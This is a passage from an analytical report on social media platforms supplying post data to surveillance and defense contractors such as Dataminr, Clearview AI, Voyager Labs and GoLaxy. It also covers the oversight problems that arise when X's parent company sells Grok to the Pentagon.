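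It is unclear whether the ban covers the Air Force contract, which is titled "A2 Publicly Available Information Alerting". A2 is the Air Force's label for its intelligence staff. If the government body in question is the Air Force as a whole, the ban doesn't apply, because the Air Force's main mission is not intelligence. If it is the A2 staff, Dataminr would need a private exception to supply X's posts. The license makes its own terms confidential, so outsiders can't check whether X has granted one.

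X's guidance for developers prohibits surveillance use "by any entity" and adds "Period." It also tells developers never to infer a user's politics, religion or sexual orientation, and bars them from training large AI models on X's data, "with the exception of Grok".

### SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group was a British company that studied audiences and designed persuasion campaigns for governments and armed forces. It worked for Britain's defense ministry, trained NATO staff, and had a contract with the US State Department's center for countering foreign propaganda. In 2013 it set up Cambridge Analytica, with money from the Republican donor Robert Mercer, to sell similar methods to American political campaigns.

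In 2014 SCL arranged to get Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher whose quiz app also collected data on its users' friends. Facebook later estimated that the app exposed the data of up to 87 million people worldwide. Cambridge Analytica spent about $800,000 on the project, according to The New York Times, or roughly one cent a profile. Facebook allowed Kogan to collect the data, but he broke its rules by passing it on.

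The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook asked Kogan and the company to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had. It did not suspend them until March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told The Observer and The New York Times that copies still existed. Cambridge Analytica and SCL shut down within two months. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices.

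Facebook had already ended the access that let Kogan collect data on users' friends, in 2014 for new apps and in 2015 for existing ones. The change did not remove copies of data already collected. A platform that has handed over data can ask for it to be deleted but usually can't verify that it was.

Britain's data protection regulator seized the company's computers and found in 2020 that its methods were mostly well-known ones using widely available technology. Some of the company's staff doubted its predictions. There is no public evidence that SCL used the Facebook profiles in its defense work. The case is good evidence that a defense contractor's affiliate could obtain data on tens of millions of people, but not that the data gave it unusual power over them.

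### Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. It scraped photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites and converted each face into a list of numbers. A customer can upload a picture of a person to find other photographs of them, with links to the sources. The New York Times revealed the company's work in January 2020, when its database held about three billion images. It has since grown to tens of billions.

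Twitter, Google, Facebook and others sent Clearview letters demanding that it stop scraping their sites. Clearview replied that it had a constitutional right to collect public information, and continued. It had no license that the platforms could revoke, and they did not sue.

Most of Clearview's known customers are police and immigration agencies, but some are military. In March 2022 Ukraine's defense ministry began using the service, which Clearview offered for free, according to Reuters. Possible uses included vetting people at checkpoints and identifying the dead. Clearview's database was well suited to this because it included more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. The US Air Force paid about $50,000 for research on connecting the service to augmented reality glasses for guards at its bases.

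Regulators did more than the platforms. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says that European law does not apply to it, and the authorities have had great difficulty collecting the fines. In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the ACLU barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies but did not restrict sales to federal agencies or the military. People in a separate American class action received the right to a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford a large payment, so they will gain if Clearview sells more face searches.

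Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million, but a tribunal canceled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities British data protection law does not cover. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and held that a private company does not acquire a foreign state's exemption by selling to it. The EU takes a similar position, which would apply to xAI's sales to the Pentagon.

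### Voyager Labs

Voyager Labs, an Israeli company, sells software that collects a person's posts and contacts and looks for signs of criminal or extremist ties. The Los Angeles police tried it in 2019. New York's police had already bought the company's products under a contract worth nearly $9 million. Records that the Brennan Center obtained in 2021 showed how Voyager promoted the software.

One case study concerned a man who attacked the naval air station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in 2020. According to the Guardian, Voyager claimed that its software had rated the attacker a high risk based on social media accounts, and its evidence included religious posts and expressions of pride in Arab heritage. Voyager ran the analysis after the attack, when it already knew he was the attacker. Millions of peaceful people post similar things, so a test that relied on such posts would have the same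 base-rate problem as SKYNET.

Meta sued Voyager in January 2023, alleging that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to scrape the posts, likes, friends, photos and group memberships of over 600,000 Facebook users. Some of that material was visible only to people logged in to Facebook, so the defense that the data was public is weaker for Voyager than for Dataminr. Meta disabled the accounts and asked the court to ban Voyager from its platforms. Voyager's known American customers were police, but the method would be the same for a military buyer.

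### GoLaxy

GoLaxy is a Chinese company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of its leaked internal documents, which The New York Times also reported on. According to the documents, GoLaxy had gathered data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Its system could profile people from their online activity and use a language model to write posts suited to them.

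The documents link GoLaxy to Chinese security and military bodies and describe work on Hong Kong and on Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or doing psychological profiling and told the newspaper that its products mainly used open-source data. The researchers found no sign that it had yet run a campaign in the United States. Internal documents can exaggerate what a product does, especially if a company wrote them to impress customers, so the leak is weak evidence of how well GoLaxy's products work, though it is fairly good evidence of what the company was building.

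No platform is known to have licensed data to GoLaxy, so it most likely scraped the data it used. The case supports the Pentagon's argument that adversaries will use American posts regardless of what American companies refuse to do.

### Did cutting contractors off work?

| Firm | Main source of data | What the platform did | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofeedia | Licensed feeds | Ended access | Mostly stopped |
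| Dataminr | Licensed firehose | Barred intelligence agencies and fusion centers | FBI, police and military sales continued |
| Cambridge Analytica | An app that Facebook had permitted | Asked for deletion, suspended it over two years later | Copies survived |
| Clearview AI | Scraping | Sent legal letters | None visible |
| Voyager Labs | Fake accounts | Disabled the accounts and sued | Unclear |
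| GoLaxy | Probably scraping | Nothing known | None |

Cutting off data access worked best against companies that depended on a license and had no other source, and it hardly affected companies that had never asked for permission. Scraping is slower and less complete than a licensed feed of all posts, though, so refusing a license still makes large-scale monitoring harder and more expensive.

Agencies could usually buy from other suppliers. The eight offers for the Air Force contract show that there are now several substitutes, and data brokers sell location records that can serve some of the same purposes. Poulson reports that Zignal Labs, another monitoring company, has also had firehose access. What the intelligence agencies used after Twitter's 2016 refusal isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they lost anything important.

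One clear benefit of the written bans was that outsiders could press platforms to enforce them. The ACLU could get the fusion centers' accounts closed because the accounts broke a Twitter rule. Apart from Twitter's refusal in 2016, the public learned of these practices from records requests, journalists or leaks before any platform took public action.

### The contractors' defense

The contractors argue that they only read what people chose to publish. Dataminr and X have both denied that passing on public posts is surveillance. The argument is strongest for alerts about events. If 40 people post that a bridge has collapsed, a warning to the fire service reveals little about any of them, and most would probably want it sent. The argument is weaker for an alert that names the organizer of a lawful march, even though the organizer's post is just as public.

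Dataminr quickly alerted US agencies to the 2015 attacks in Paris and the 2016 attacks in Brussels. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company said its Brussels alert came about ten minutes before news reports. Ten minutes can help an embassy lock its doors or a commander account for troops. But these alerts came after the attacks began, so they are evidence that such services speed up the response, not that they prevent attacks.

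*Twitter Blocks U.S. Intelligence Agencies from Dataminr* (Walsh, 2016) quotes John C. Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, calling it "hypocritical" to sell the data to companies while denying it to the government. It is somewhat odd for a hedge fund to learn of a bombing before the CIA does. But, as with bought location data, only the government can act against the people concerned, which is a reason to attach conditions to its use of the data. Allowing alerts about attacks and disasters, barring alerts about protests and named individuals, and letting an outsider inspect the watchlists would keep most of the benefit.

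### When the platform's owner is the supplier

X supplies posts to Dataminr, a separate company that analyzes them and sells the result to an agency. X has reasons to police Dataminr, including its reputation with users, and can end the license without losing its own defense business. If the agency uses Grok with live search instead, SpaceX owns both X and the company doing the analysis, so cutting off access over misuse would mean cutting off part of its own business.

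X's terms for outside developers presumably don't bind xAI, because X enters into its enterprise license on behalf of itself "and its affiliates", which would make xAI one of the companies granting access. An outside developer that inferred users' religion for an army would break X's rules, but xAI has agreed to let the government use Grok for any lawful purpose on classified systems.

X's terms could still matter if an agency loads X posts from an outside vendor onto a classified network and has Grok profile the people who wrote them. The ban covers the posts and anything derived from them, whichever model is used, so the vendor would need X's written approval. But X would have to decide whether to enforce its rules against a customer of its parent company.

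Users had only a weak independent check on surveillance even before Musk bought Twitter. The company had a stake in Dataminr, let the FBI become a customer, and gave itself the power to waive its own ban. The check worked mainly when a civil liberties group or a newspaper put pressure on the company. Such campaigns can now realistically ask for less. In 2016 the ACLU could ask Twitter to cut off Geofeedia, and Twitter gave up one small customer. Asking X to cut off Grok for Government would mean asking SpaceX to abandon a product that the Pentagon has called vital to national security.

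Public records requests are also less likely to reveal a problem. They uncovered Geofeedia's marketing and the Marshals' alerts because police forces and civilian agencies held the emails. Agencies can withhold classified records, and if the platform and the analyst belong to the same corporate group, there may be no contract between them to request. X could restore some of this oversight by publishing every written exception to its surveillance ban and holding xAI to the same ban and disclosure.
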